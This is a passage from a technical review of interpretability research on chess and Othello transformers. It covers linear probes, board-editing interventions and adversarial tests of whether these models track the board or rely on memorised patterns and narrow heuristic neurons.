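A model could also use part of a rule across several motifs without having the whole rule. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) identified a component in a strong chess network that responds to possible checks by a rook or queen along a file. It responds in many positions, but it does so even with up to two pieces in the way, so its response alone doesn't establish that the line is clear.

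The argument for general rules is also weaker for sound play than for legal play. A few rules settle whether any move is legal, but whether a sacrifice works can depend on a defence several moves later. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) suggests that training on the best moves in games may not easily produce skill at puzzles. Even for legality, general language models don't seem to have learned a complete rule. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that their illegal moves increased sharply in positions unlike those they had probably seen in training, although the rules are the same in every position.

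## How researchers read a board from a model's activations

If a knight on f6 blocks the queen's path to f7, a model that reads only a list of moves must work out that the knight is there to reliably reject `Qxf7`. Researchers look for this information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading the text and predicting the next token. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations which piece, if any, is on a given square.

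### Training a linear probe

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, built such probes for Chess-GPT, which reads PGN one character at a time. At every character, each layer passes a list of 512 numbers to the next, and Karvonen recorded these numbers while running the trained model on games. The choice of character matters because some characters carry little information about the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, a later study of the same model, recorded them at the full stop after each move number, when Black's move is complete and White is about to play.

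For each recording, a chess program can replay the moves to find the correct position. The probe then chooses among 13 labels for each square: empty, or one of six types of piece belonging to either player. Its formula is

P(i,l) = softmax(A(l) · W(i,l)),

where A(l) is the list of 512 activations after layer l, W(i,l) is a table of 512 × 13 weights for square i, and P(i,l) is the resulting set of 13 probabilities. Multiplying A by W gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations. Softmax turns the scores z₁, …, z₁₃ into probabilities that add up to one, by dividing e^(zₖ) for each label by the sum of these terms over all 13. Training changes only the weights in W and leaves the language model as it was. With 64 squares, one layer needs about 426,000 weights.

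Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which Chess-GPT had seen in training. The best probe labelled 99.6% of squares correctly.

The probe is kept simple because a powerful classifier might compute the board from traces of the moves in the activations, and its success would then reveal little about the model. A weighted sum can do far less of this computation. To measure how much it can still do, Karvonen trained the same probes on copies of the model with random weights, which had learned nothing about chess. These probes got about 75% of squares right. This is a modest result, since a chess board never has more than 32 pieces and a probe that always predicted "empty" would be right on at least half the squares.

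### Black and white, or mine and yours

Karvonen's study followed work on Othello by Li and colleagues, who trained two versions of a model called Othello-GPT. The version trained on championship games chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time. The other was trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model.

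Linear probes at first recovered little of the board from these models. At the best layer of the synthetic-game version, they mislabelled 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained model. Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its error rate was 1.7% for the synthetic-game version and 9.4% for the championship version, but still above 25% for the untrained model. The championship version, which made more illegal moves, also had the less readable board, but two models are too few to establish a link.

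In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had been inaccurate because of how the squares were labelled. Li and colleagues had labelled each square as black, white or empty. When Nanda and colleagues labelled each square as holding a disc of the player about to move, a disc of the opponent, or nothing, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

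The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a model that predicts both players' moves can reuse the same calculations if it stores discs as "mine" and "yours". The same activations then mean black on one move and white on the next, and a probe that takes a single weighted sum of them cannot make that switch. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own model and found that probe accuracy rose from 75.7% to 99.5% when they labelled discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A low probe score can therefore result from the researchers' choice of labels even when the model has the information.

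A model might also store the board more than once, in which case a probe would find only one of the copies. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by erasing the activation directions its probe used and training a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance level for three labels. This makes a second linear copy at the same layer unlikely, but the model could still store another copy in a different layer or in a form that linear probes can't read.

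### The board in Chess-GPT

Karvonen trained two versions of Chess-GPT on 16 million human games from Lichess. The smaller, with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, chose legal moves 99.6% of the time. The larger, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, did so 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of the model's games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't repeating stored games.

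Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen labelled pieces as "mine" or "yours" and used separate probes for White's moves and Black's. The best probe reached 99.1% accuracy on the smaller model and 99.6% on the larger. The board was most readable at layer 6 of the smaller model and at about layer 12 of the larger one.

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may not use it. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer Othello model and found that a linear probe could read the board from its activations fairly well, yet changing that board did little to change the model's moves. Researchers test whether a model uses the information with an intervention, altering the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. Li and colleagues altered the activations of Othello-GPT until their probe classified one disc as the other colour. They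 then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The average was just as low for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the probe's directions to the activations.

Karvonen's version for chess deletes a piece. If Chess-GPT was about to move its pawn from c2, he changed the activations to

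x′ = x − αp,

where x is the original list of activations, p is the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" and α sets the strength of the change. The text of the game still implied a pawn on c2. He did this in 5,000 positions, drew five moves from the model in each, and checked whether they would be legal with the piece gone. Without the intervention about 41% were, mainly because the model kept moving the deleted piece. With it, the figure was 92.0% for the larger model and 90.4% for the smaller.

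This success rate mostly reflects whether the model stops moving a piece that is no longer on its internal board. For the captures on f7, it matters more whether the model takes account of a piece that stands in the way. Karvonen's results hint that deleting a piece also frees its square for other pieces. After the intervention, 14.6% of the larger model's moves were illegal on the real board, compared with 0.1% before. The model sometimes moved other pieces onto occupied squares. In Karvonen's example, a queen goes from d3 to c2, where the real pawn still stands. The intervention also had side effects, such as making the other pawns less distinct to the probe.

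*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* has since challenged the idea that boards found by probes play a causal role. Its results are not directly comparable with Karvonen's. Its probes read the final layer and labelled pieces as white or black, whereas Karvonen's worked best on an earlier layer and labelled pieces as "mine" or "yours".

### An estimate of the players' skill

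Chess-GPT's activations also contain an estimate of the players' skill. This matters here because imitating weak players is another possible explanation for bad moves. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) below 1550 from those above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% on an untrained copy.

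He then averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and used the difference as a "skill vector". In ordinary games against Stockfish's weakest level, adding it raised the larger model's score only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%.

Adding the skill vector had a much larger effect in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen's probe also classed 99.4% of these games as low-skill. This supports Carlini's suggestion that a model plays badly after bizarre moves partly because it infers that the players are weak. But the skill vector restored only about half of the lost score, so a corrupted internal board or replayed patterns could account for the rest.

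### What the text gives away

An untrained model is a fairly weak baseline, because it hasn't learned even the obvious regularities in game records. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing a probe's score with a "floor", the best score a classifier can reach from a simple summary of the input.

For Othello, Garg's summary recorded who had placed each disc but left out all the flips. The summary alone was enough to label 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. The linear probe for those labels scored only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks the board. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the summary alone scored 81% and the probe scored 99%, which by Garg's calculation is 92% of the way from the summary's score to a perfect one. The finding of Nanda and colleagues therefore still holds under the stricter test.

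Garg did not test chess, but a baseline for chess could assign to each square the last piece recorded as arriving there. This baseline would correctly put Black's knight on f6 after `4... Nf6`, but it would wrongly leave a white queen on h5 after `4. Qf3`, because SAN omits the starting square. A probe that beat this baseline would show that the model had computed which squares the moves had emptied.

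A method can also infer much of the early board from just the number of characters since the start of the game, because every game begins from the same position and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a while. For this reason *Measuring Progress* left pieces on their starting squares out of its scores. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses pieces or reports pieces that aren't there. When the researchers counted pieces on their starting squares, one method scored 0.52 on the first layer's activations, which contain very little information about the board, but it scored only 0.01 without those pieces.

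The linear probe on layer 6 passed this test, scoring 0.99 on the full board and 0.98 without empty squares or pieces still on their starting squares. A probe on an untrained model scored only 0.26. This gap is much wider than the one between 99.6% and 75%, and it is better evidence that Chess-GPT computes a board. The stricter score is less informative about the f7 example, though, because it counts the knight on f6 but ignores Black's king on e8 and pawn on f7, which are still on their starting squares.

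The method that failed on the first layer was a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe finds only what researchers train it to find, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns without any labels. It rebuilds each list of activations x from a large stock of learned directions dᵢ, called features:

x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b,

where fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, b is a constant, and training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. The researchers used 1,000 games to find features that reliably signalled a particular piece on a particular square, meaning that they were right at least 95% of the time when active. In 1,000 other games, these features alone reconstructed the board after layer 6 with an F1 score of 0.85. Features from an untrained model scored 0.01. So much of the board is visible even without labels to guide the search, though the linear probe recovered more of it.

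### Pieces are easier to read than pins

The position of each piece is only the raw material for judging a tactic. *Measuring Progress* also trained linear probes on layer 6 to detect properties that depend on how the pieces relate to one another. These are the F1 scores for several of them, with the pieces themselves for comparison:

| Property | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which piece is on each square | 0.98 | 0.26 |
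| Which squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Whether the player can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Which squares the player can legally move to | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Whether the player has a fork on major pieces | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Whether a piece is pinned to its king | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Whether the player can capture the opponent's queen | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The probes detected available checks fairly well, and a check is often part of a tactic's cue. They were much worse at detecting a pin, which can make the same check illegal. Partial memorisation would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Forks and pins may be rarer, which tends to lower an F1 score. The model could also compute them after layer 6 or store them in a nonlinear form, which the early Othello results suggest is possible. The researchers say that more experiments are needed to establish whether the model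 represents these properties at all.

### One wrong square

Even an accuracy of 99.6% per square leaves room for many faulty boards. Suppose that a probe mislabels each square with probability 0.004 and that errors on different squares are independent. The chance that all 64 labels are correct is

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.774,

so nearly 23% of boards contain at least one error. At 99.1% per square, the figure for the smaller Chess-GPT, the chance of a perfect board falls to about 56%.

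A probe's errors on different squares may not be independent. If it puts a knight on g8 instead of f6, it gets both squares wrong. An error rate of 0.4% per square means an average of 0.256 wrong squares per board, but the share of boards with any error depends on how the errors are grouped. That share would be 25.6% if no board had more than one error, 12.8% if every faulty board had exactly two, and 0.4% if the probe always got either every square right or all 64 wrong. The average per square is the same in all three cases, so researchers who want to know the accuracy for whole boards have to measure it directly.

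Most errors in the decoded board wouldn't affect a given move. A misplaced pawn on a7 has no bearing on `Qxf7`, but with White's queen on f3, a single error on f6 can make an illegal capture look like mate. The larger Chess-GPT makes illegal moves only 0.2% of the time. If the independent estimate of 23% is roughly right, most of the probe's errors either don't matter for the chosen move or come from the probe rather than the model.

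Errors are probably not spread evenly over the board. In the smaller Chess-GPT, Karvonen's probes had an F1 score of 0.993 for empty squares but only 0.973 for the opponent's rooks, the lowest of any piece. A model that misses a rook on d8 could play `Re8#` as a back-rank mate when the move is a blunder. How long a square has been unchanged may also matter. In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues found that probes of moderate size read a square best when it had been in its current state for some time, but not for too long. If the same holds in chess, a model could have trouble with a knight that has just reached f6 and with a rook that has stood on d8 for fifteen moves.

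Nanda and colleagues checked whether the board read from Othello-GPT's activations was correct on all 64 squares at once. Towards the end of games, it was more common for no layer to have a fully correct board, and the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that it may use simpler methods late in the game, when most squares are full. The model may therefore not need a fully correct board to play legally in some positions.

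*Chess-World-Model* sets the strictest standard for chess. It trains models to output the position directly, without a probe, and counts an answer as wrong if any of its 75 labels (the 64 squares plus details such as castling rights) is wrong. Its largest models got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions completely right on human games, but only 96.60% to 99.03% on random legal games of the same length. Near-perfect accuracy on ordinary games can therefore depend partly on how ordinary the positions are. A probe's average accuracy over such games could stay high even if the model often misread the board when the cue for a tactic is present but a pinned or blocking piece spoils it, because few positions in those games are of that kind.

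## Whether the model uses its board to choose a move

A probe might find a knight on f6 in a model's activations, and the model might still write `Qxf7`. To test whether models use the board to choose a move, researchers have looked for positions where a model plays an illegal move and checked whether its moves depend on the board that a probe reads.

### Good scores without a coherent map

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model uses its board to choose a move. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and the only rule is that nobody may add to a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

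Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whole continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, some continuation is legal after only one of them, and the model should accept it only there. Carlini's puzzles were an informal version of the first test. His model solved them only half as often after bizarre moves.

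Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost every turn the models predicted was possible, and a linear probe located the taxi correctly more than 90% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, a model trained on shortest routes accepted the same continuations after both only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on random walks.

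The difference mattered once the taxi left its planned route. The shortest-route model normally completed 99% of its trips with valid directions. This fell to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random valid ones, and to 8% when they replaced 10%. The random-walk model still completed 74% of its trips when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

Vafa and colleagues found the same split between the two Othello models of Li and colleagues, which had looked similar on the older tests. The model trained on synthetic games did well, but the one trained on championship games treated most pairs of openings that reach the same board as if they led to different boards. It also failed as soon as the researchers made it play something other than its top-ranked moves.

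### Opponents that look for an illegal reply

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, which András Balogh and Márk Jelasity of the University of Szeged released in February 2026, took this approach to chess. Their standard is soundness. A model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s with W(s) ≠ ∅,

where s is the list of moves so far, W(s) is the set of legal continuations and m(s) is the one the model chooses. A single illegal reply proves that a model is unsound, but no number of clean games can prove that it is sound. The standard also ignores the quality of the moves, so a model that gave its queen away in every game could pass.

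Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models of 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contain random legal games, numbering 500,000, 2 million and 10 million. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from a collection called Millionbase, 8 million games Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. Two of the objectives are next-token prediction and the even spread over legal moves described earlier. The other two are the same objectives with a board probe trained together with the model.

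In the main test, the model plays Black after each of 1,000 ten-move openings from its own training games. White always plays legal moves and succeeds if the model writes an illegal move or ends the game too early. There are five versions of White. The most aggressive tries every legal move a and looks up the model's probability for its likeliest illegal reply b:

score(a) = max M(b | s, a) over all illegal b.

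The opponent then plays the move with the highest score. Suppose Black's queen on f6 attacks a pawn on f2, and White can block the file with a knight on f3. If the model would still give `f6f2` a high probability after the block, that raises the knight move's score.

The second opponent plays the move after which the board probe's error is highest. If the model relies on the board that the probe reads, errors in that board should lead to illegal moves. The third opponent, based on the detours of Vafa and colleagues, plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability. One of the remaining two plays at random, and the other plays the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability.

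These are the shares of games in which each opponent succeeded against two of the next-token models:

| How White chooses | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million Lichess games |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of an illegal reply | 97.2% | about 39% |
| Largest probe error | 54.1% | about 6% |
| Least likely legal move | 51.6% | about 7% |
| Random legal move | 67.3% | 10.7% |
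| Model's own favourite move | 17.2% | 28.7% |

On ordinary test games, these two models made legal moves at almost the same rate, 99.86% and 99.85%. None of the 24 models was sound, and for most of them at least one opponent succeeded nearly every time. The opponent that looked for illegal replies was always the strongest. Random play is a much easier test, and *Chess-World-Model*, which relies on it, acknowledges that adversarial sequences may reveal further weaknesses.

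The 97.2% includes both games in which the model wrote an illegal move (44.5% of all games) and games it wrongly ended (50.2%). Against random moves, the corresponding figures were 9.3% and 16.4%, which leaves 41.6 percentage points of the 67.3% unexplained. Many of those failures may have come after move 150, where the training games stop and the models often break down, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. Even so, a deliberate search evidently finds many illegal replies that would not come up in ordinary games.

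### Random games against human games

In the table, the model trained on human games looks much sounder than the one trained on random games. Vafa and colleagues had found the opposite with models of taxi routes and Othello.

Balogh and Jelasity think the appearance is misleading. A model trained on human games predicts moves that are strong as well as legal, and they suggest that this keeps games close to the kind it was trained on. To test this, they replaced the familiar openings with random legal moves that were not in the training set. The strongest opponent's success rate against the Lichess model rose from about 39% to 66.7% after 20 such moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. The unfamiliar openings were also longer than the ten-move familiar ones, so length may explain part of the rise, but the model clearly had not learned rules that work equally well in every position.

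The two studies' scoring methods probably also contribute to their disagreement. Balogh and Jelasity's main test always takes the likeliest token, which favours a model of human games over a model of random games. In a position with 30 legal moves, a good model of random games gives each a probability of about 3%, so an illegal move with 4% becomes its top choice. A model of human games might give the same illegal move 4% but give 40% to one strong move, so the test would miss the error. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens had a probability above 1%. That cut-off would catch the illegal move in both models, but it would also penalise the model of human games for every legal blunder to which it gave less than 1%.

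Another of Balogh and Jelasity's experiments fits this explanation. When they sampled each token from the model's four most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, the strongest opponent's success rate against the Lichess model rose to 65.4%. Its success rate against the random-game model hardly changed, at 95.8%. The Lichess model had been giving significant probability to illegal continuations, and always taking the top token had hidden many of them.

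Neither study shows which games teach the rules better. The model trained on human games is less likely to play an illegal move in the positions it usually reaches, if it always plays its first choice. Partial memorisation can therefore go unnoticed in ordinary play, because a model can give a blocked capture a substantial probability and still never play it.

### The model's own moves against random moves

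The Lichess model failed in 28.7% of games when White played the model's own top-ranked moves, but in only 10.7% when White played at random. This is odd, because unfamiliar moves should cause more trouble than familiar ones. Familiar play may lead the model into positions where it replays a known move without checking it.

The types of failure make that reading hard to keep:

| | White plays the model's favourites | White plays at random |
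|---|---|---|
| All failures | 28.7% | 10.7% |
| Illegal moves | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Game wrongly ended | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Average moves after the opening | 84.8 | 50.4 |

The contrast comes almost entirely from games that the model ended too early. Illegal moves were less common when White played the model's favourites. A few percentage points in each column belong to neither category, but even if all of them were illegal moves, the totals would be 7.5% for familiar play and 8.3% otherwise.

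Resignations in the training data are an obvious cause of wrongly ended games, but they can't be the only one. In the Lichess data, 70.22% of games end before the rules require it, usually just after a blunder. A model trained on these games might end a game where a human would resign, and Balogh and Jelasity suspect that it has overfitted to such endings. But every game in the Stockfish dataset runs to a proper finish, and the next-token model trained on it still wrongly ended 13.6% of games when White played its favourite moves and 1.1% when White played at random. Perhaps some positions look to the model like the end of a game, which would be an association between a cue and a response, though not a tactical motif.

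Game length is another possible explanation for the gap, because a longer game offers more chances to fail. Games against random moves were shorter, presumably because the model quickly checkmated an opponent that made no effort to defend. Dividing the failures by the average game length gives 3.4 failures per thousand moves for the model's favourites and 2.1 for random moves, so length accounts for much of the gap but not all. For illegal moves alone, the rates are 0.35 and 0.97 per thousand, so adjusting for length makes random play look worse. The calculation is rough because the risk of failure probably changes during a game.

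The contrast isn't very stable, either. After 20 random opening moves it reversed, and the model failed in 24.4% of games against random moves and 20.3% against its own favourite moves. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the main test with a different transformer design, LLaMA, the figures were 22.9% and 28.0%, much closer together than in the original test.

The paper cannot fully separate familiarity from length. It plots total successes against each opponent move by move, which allows comparison at the same stage of the game, but it separates illegal moves from false endings only in the overall totals. It also doesn't record whether the illegal moves were common replies in the training games. Its error categories give a little more information. With the white queen on f3 and a black knight on f6, `f3f7` would count as an "erroneous move", the category for jumping over pieces. `h5f7` would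 count as moving a piece that doesn't exist, because the queen has left h5. Balogh and Jelasity regard only moves from empty squares and moves of the opponent's pieces as clear signs of a mistaken board. For every model, the most common errors also included erroneous moves and attempts to move a piece that had no legal move.

The next-token models trained on large sets of human or engine games had the most trouble with pawn moves. If their illegal moves came mainly from replayed queen and bishop captures, we would expect the most trouble with those pieces instead. But pawns also move often, and the paper doesn't adjust for that.

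### Tests of the probed board

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board a probe reads has no causal role in the choice of move.

The first evidence that the model may not use its board to choose a move comes from the opponent that attacks the probe. This opponent made the probe misread the board more often, but against the model trained on 10 million random games it was less effective than random moves. If the model chose its moves from that board, disrupting the board should have been an effective attack.

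The comparison is less damaging when it covers only illegal moves. The probe-error opponent then did better than random play, with 13.4% against 9.3%, and did better against 11 of the 12 models trained on random games. Its games against the 10-million-game model were also less than half as long, which left it fewer chances to cause an illegal move. The unexplained failures against random moves could change this ranking. The opponent also maximises the total error over all 64 squares, which can include errors that are irrelevant to the move. For example, a probe that misplaces three pawns on the far side of the board has a large error, but none of it affects whether a queen can reach f2.

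A more telling test compares the model's illegal moves with the board that the probe reads from its activations. Of the illegal moves that the probe-error opponent drew from the Lichess model, only 19.3% were legal on the probe's board. (The paper's text describes this ratio the other way round, but its conclusion makes sense only if the figure counts legal moves.) In the other four-fifths of cases, the model played a move that was illegal even on the probe's board. This could happen if the model was replaying a pattern, or if it chose its moves by some other route that never used the board the probe had found.

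Training the probe together with the model gave a similar result. It raised the share of squares the probe read correctly from the Lichess model's activations from 96.98% to almost 100%, but it did not improve the rate of legal moves on ordinary test games, which went from 99.85% to 99.83%.

The two remaining tests are weaker evidence. One compares the direction in which a small change to the final activations would most increase the error in the next token with the direction that would most increase the error in the board. In all 24 models the two directions were almost perpendicular on average, with cosine distances from 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations. But the activations have 768 dimensions, and random directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular too. Positive and negative alignments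 could also cancel out in the average.

The other test compares the moves the model gives at least 1% probability with the moves that are legal on the probe's board. The two sets often differ, but for a model trained on human games they would differ even if it used the board perfectly, because it should give less than 1% to legal blunders that people rarely play.

### Boards in earlier layers

All of these tests examine the last of the model's 12 layers, but the model may use its board in earlier layers. It might identify the knight on f6 in layer 5, use that information to reject the capture in layer 8, and rely only on a ranking of moves by layer 12. A probe could still detect a trace of the board in layer 12, and tests would correctly find that this trace has no effect on the move.

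Karvonen's results make this plausible. In his chess models, the board was clearest well before the final layer, and the estimate of the players' skill was clearest at that layer. He suggests that the model first computes the board and a range of possible moves, and that the skill estimate then influences which move it selects. Balogh and Jelasity's separately trained probe misread about 3% of squares in the Lichess model, compared with 0.4% for Karvonen's best probe. Their white-and-black labels may also have made the board harder to read.

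Their tests also don't involve changing a model's internal board to see what happens, as Karvonen did when he deleted pieces from Chess-GPT's. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats successful edits of this kind in Othello as strong evidence that a model computes a board and uses it. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the same kind of test to check whether the boards it finds in an Othello model cause the model's predictions.

 

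The choice of layers at which researchers edit the board matters. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations that pass between layers to scratch paper, on which some layers write parts of the board while others are already reading it, so controlling the board may require edits at several layers. *MetaOthello* (2026) made its edits at every layer, in models trained on more than one version of Othello's rules. A probe trained on one version could change the board under another almost as well as that version's own probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. Geometric similarity therefore poorly predicted a direction's effect on the model, which is another reason not to rely on the perpendicular directions in the chess study.

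The interventions also have limits. Karvonen reports that the linear edits that worked on Othello models trained on synthetic games gave poor results on a model trained on human games. He thought the small number of human games might be the cause, and his own success with 16 million chess games supports this. *MetaOthello* warns that editing every layer may be too strong an intervention. Karvonen's success rate of 92% shows that the board usually influences the choice of move, but in some positions the model may still play a familiar capture regardless of the board.

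Karvonen's models and those of Balogh and Jelasity also differ in size and notation, so each set of results could be right for its own models. Balogh and Jelasity have published their models and probes in *chess-models*, and other researchers could train new probes on the earlier layers and edit the boards those probes find. The most useful positions would be those where the model has already written an illegal move. If an earlier layer holds a board that forbids the move, and edits to that board change the model's other moves but not this one, then the model is overriding a board that it normally uses. If the earlier board is wrong as well, the simpler explanation is that the model failed to track the pieces.

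## Local pattern detectors inside board-game models

A model could represent the board accurately and nearly always play legally by adding up many narrow rules instead of learning the general ones. Each narrow rule depends on a few squares and is usually right. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues proposed this account in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), after analysing the internals of the Othello-GPT trained on random legal games. If chess models work similarly, an illegal capture on f7 could come from one narrow rule that the others did not cancel.

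### One neuron in Othello-GPT

In Othello, a player places a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs is trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, and every disc stays on the board for the rest of the game.

Each layer of Othello-GPT has attention heads, which copy information from earlier moves to the current one, and 2,048 neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations and, if the sum is high enough, adds a fixed pattern of numbers back to them. Neuron 421 in layer 1 (the second layer, since the numbering starts at 0) follows roughly this rule:

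*If the last disc went to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".*

"Theirs" refers to the player who has just taken A4, because the other player moves next. The four squares form a line from the edge of the board to the centre. The rule doesn't need to check that D4 is occupied, because D4 holds a disc from the start of the game.

Three attention heads in layer 0 detect whether B4 is among the earlier moves. If it is, they turn off a second neuron that would otherwise suppress neuron 421.

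Neuron 421 ignores the colours of the discs. Suppose Black has just played A4, so the neuron marks all three squares as black. The rules of Othello determine when that is correct:

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | Effect of the move on this line | "All three are black" |
|---|---|---|
| white, white, black | B4 and C4 flip | right |
| white, black, black | B4 flips | right |
| black, black, black | none | right |
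| white, black, white | B4 flips | wrong about D4 |
| black, black, white | none | wrong about D4 |
| black, white, black | none | wrong about C4 |
| black, white, white | none | wrong about C4 and D4 |
| white, white, white | depends on the squares beyond D4 | right only if a black disc closes the line |

The rule works better than it appears to from the table, because the eight cases aren't equally likely. A legal move on A4 has to trap at least one opposing disc, and this is one of only five lines on which it can.

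When the neuron wrongly marked B4 or C4, Lin and colleagues found that the model still reached the right colour, but in later layers than usual. A neuron that responds when A4 lands beside a disc of its own colour could, for example, cancel the change to C4. Probes show the model's estimates for individual squares rising and falling repeatedly over the first five layers, as one would expect if many fallible rules were adding to and subtracting from them. Neuron 421 also works in only one place, so the model needs other neurons to detect the same pattern one line over.

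### From narrow rules to legal moves

Later layers contain neurons that detect when a particular move is legal. Othello has 1,036 board patterns that make some move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a group of patterns for the same move and almost never to anything else. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns at an F1 score above 0.99, and 90.6% at a score above 0.9.

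Switching these neurons off in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move they supported by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. In the last layer, switching them off raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons normally lower it. Some neurons respond mostly to how long the game has lasted. This also helps the model predict moves, since a corner move is impossible at the start and fairly common near the end, but it requires no knowledge of the board.

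A comment under the post suggests why a transformer might rely on such rules. To compute which discs a move flips, the model needs the colours on the previous board. It finishes computing that board only around layer 5, and each layer can read only what lower layers computed for earlier moves. By the time the finished board is available, the model should already have finished the next one, so it has to use partial information that is probably right.

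Another commenter questions whether "heuristics" is the right word. An ordinary program that checked every line on the board at once would also look like a mass of small, unrelated checks. A network whose checks all followed from one short description would have learned the full rule in parallel form. Finding narrow detectors therefore doesn't establish partial memorisation, which depends on whether the detectors together cover all the rule's conditions.

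Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that Othello-GPT also has a single compact algorithm. They suggested that its rare illegal moves might occur in unusual positions that the narrow rules handle badly, but left this question for later work.

### Decision trees for neurons

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree on 6,000 games to predict how active the neuron would be. The tree reaches each prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state of a square (mine, theirs or empty), the last move, or which discs had just flipped. A path that ends in high activity can be read as a rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which describes a diagonal line that makes C0 a legal move.

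In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%). Each path had at most four questions, which limits the patterns the trees could represent. For example, a move that flips three discs in a line has five conditions: one empty square, three opposing discs and one of the player's own discs.

The researchers then replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed those neurons or fixed them at their average activity, accuracy fell sharply, most in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore captured much of what those neurons contribute.

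In a finer test, for each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons that matched one pattern, then compared positions containing that pattern with positions containing the other. The move lost more than 90% of its original probability in 28.7% of positions with the targeted pattern and 9.4% of positions with the other. It lost more than 99% in 5.8% and 1.5% of these positions, respectively. For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, the last two figures were 7.7% and 0.76%.

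The neurons help make the moves their rules describe more likely. But in most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, so the model has other ways to reach the same answer. The paper suggests that one may be the circuits in Maar (2025), *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which carry colour changes from one move to the next across the whole board. Its own trees can't describe these circuits. Some of these other mechanisms may well be more general than the neurons.

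### Illegal moves as faulty transitions

In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) asked whether Othello-GPT's activations contain information about the allowed changes from one board state to another, as well as about the board itself. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without trapping anything, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent.

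The model first generated 1,000 games, sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. Every move was legal in 885 of them, which works out to about one illegal move in 500.

To test how the model's board changes, one experiment compared each of 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc with another legal move that leaves that disc alone. A board probe's odds that the disc belonged to one player rather than the other differed by a factor of more than a million between the two moves. The board in the activations therefore changes as the trapping rule requires, at least for legal moves.

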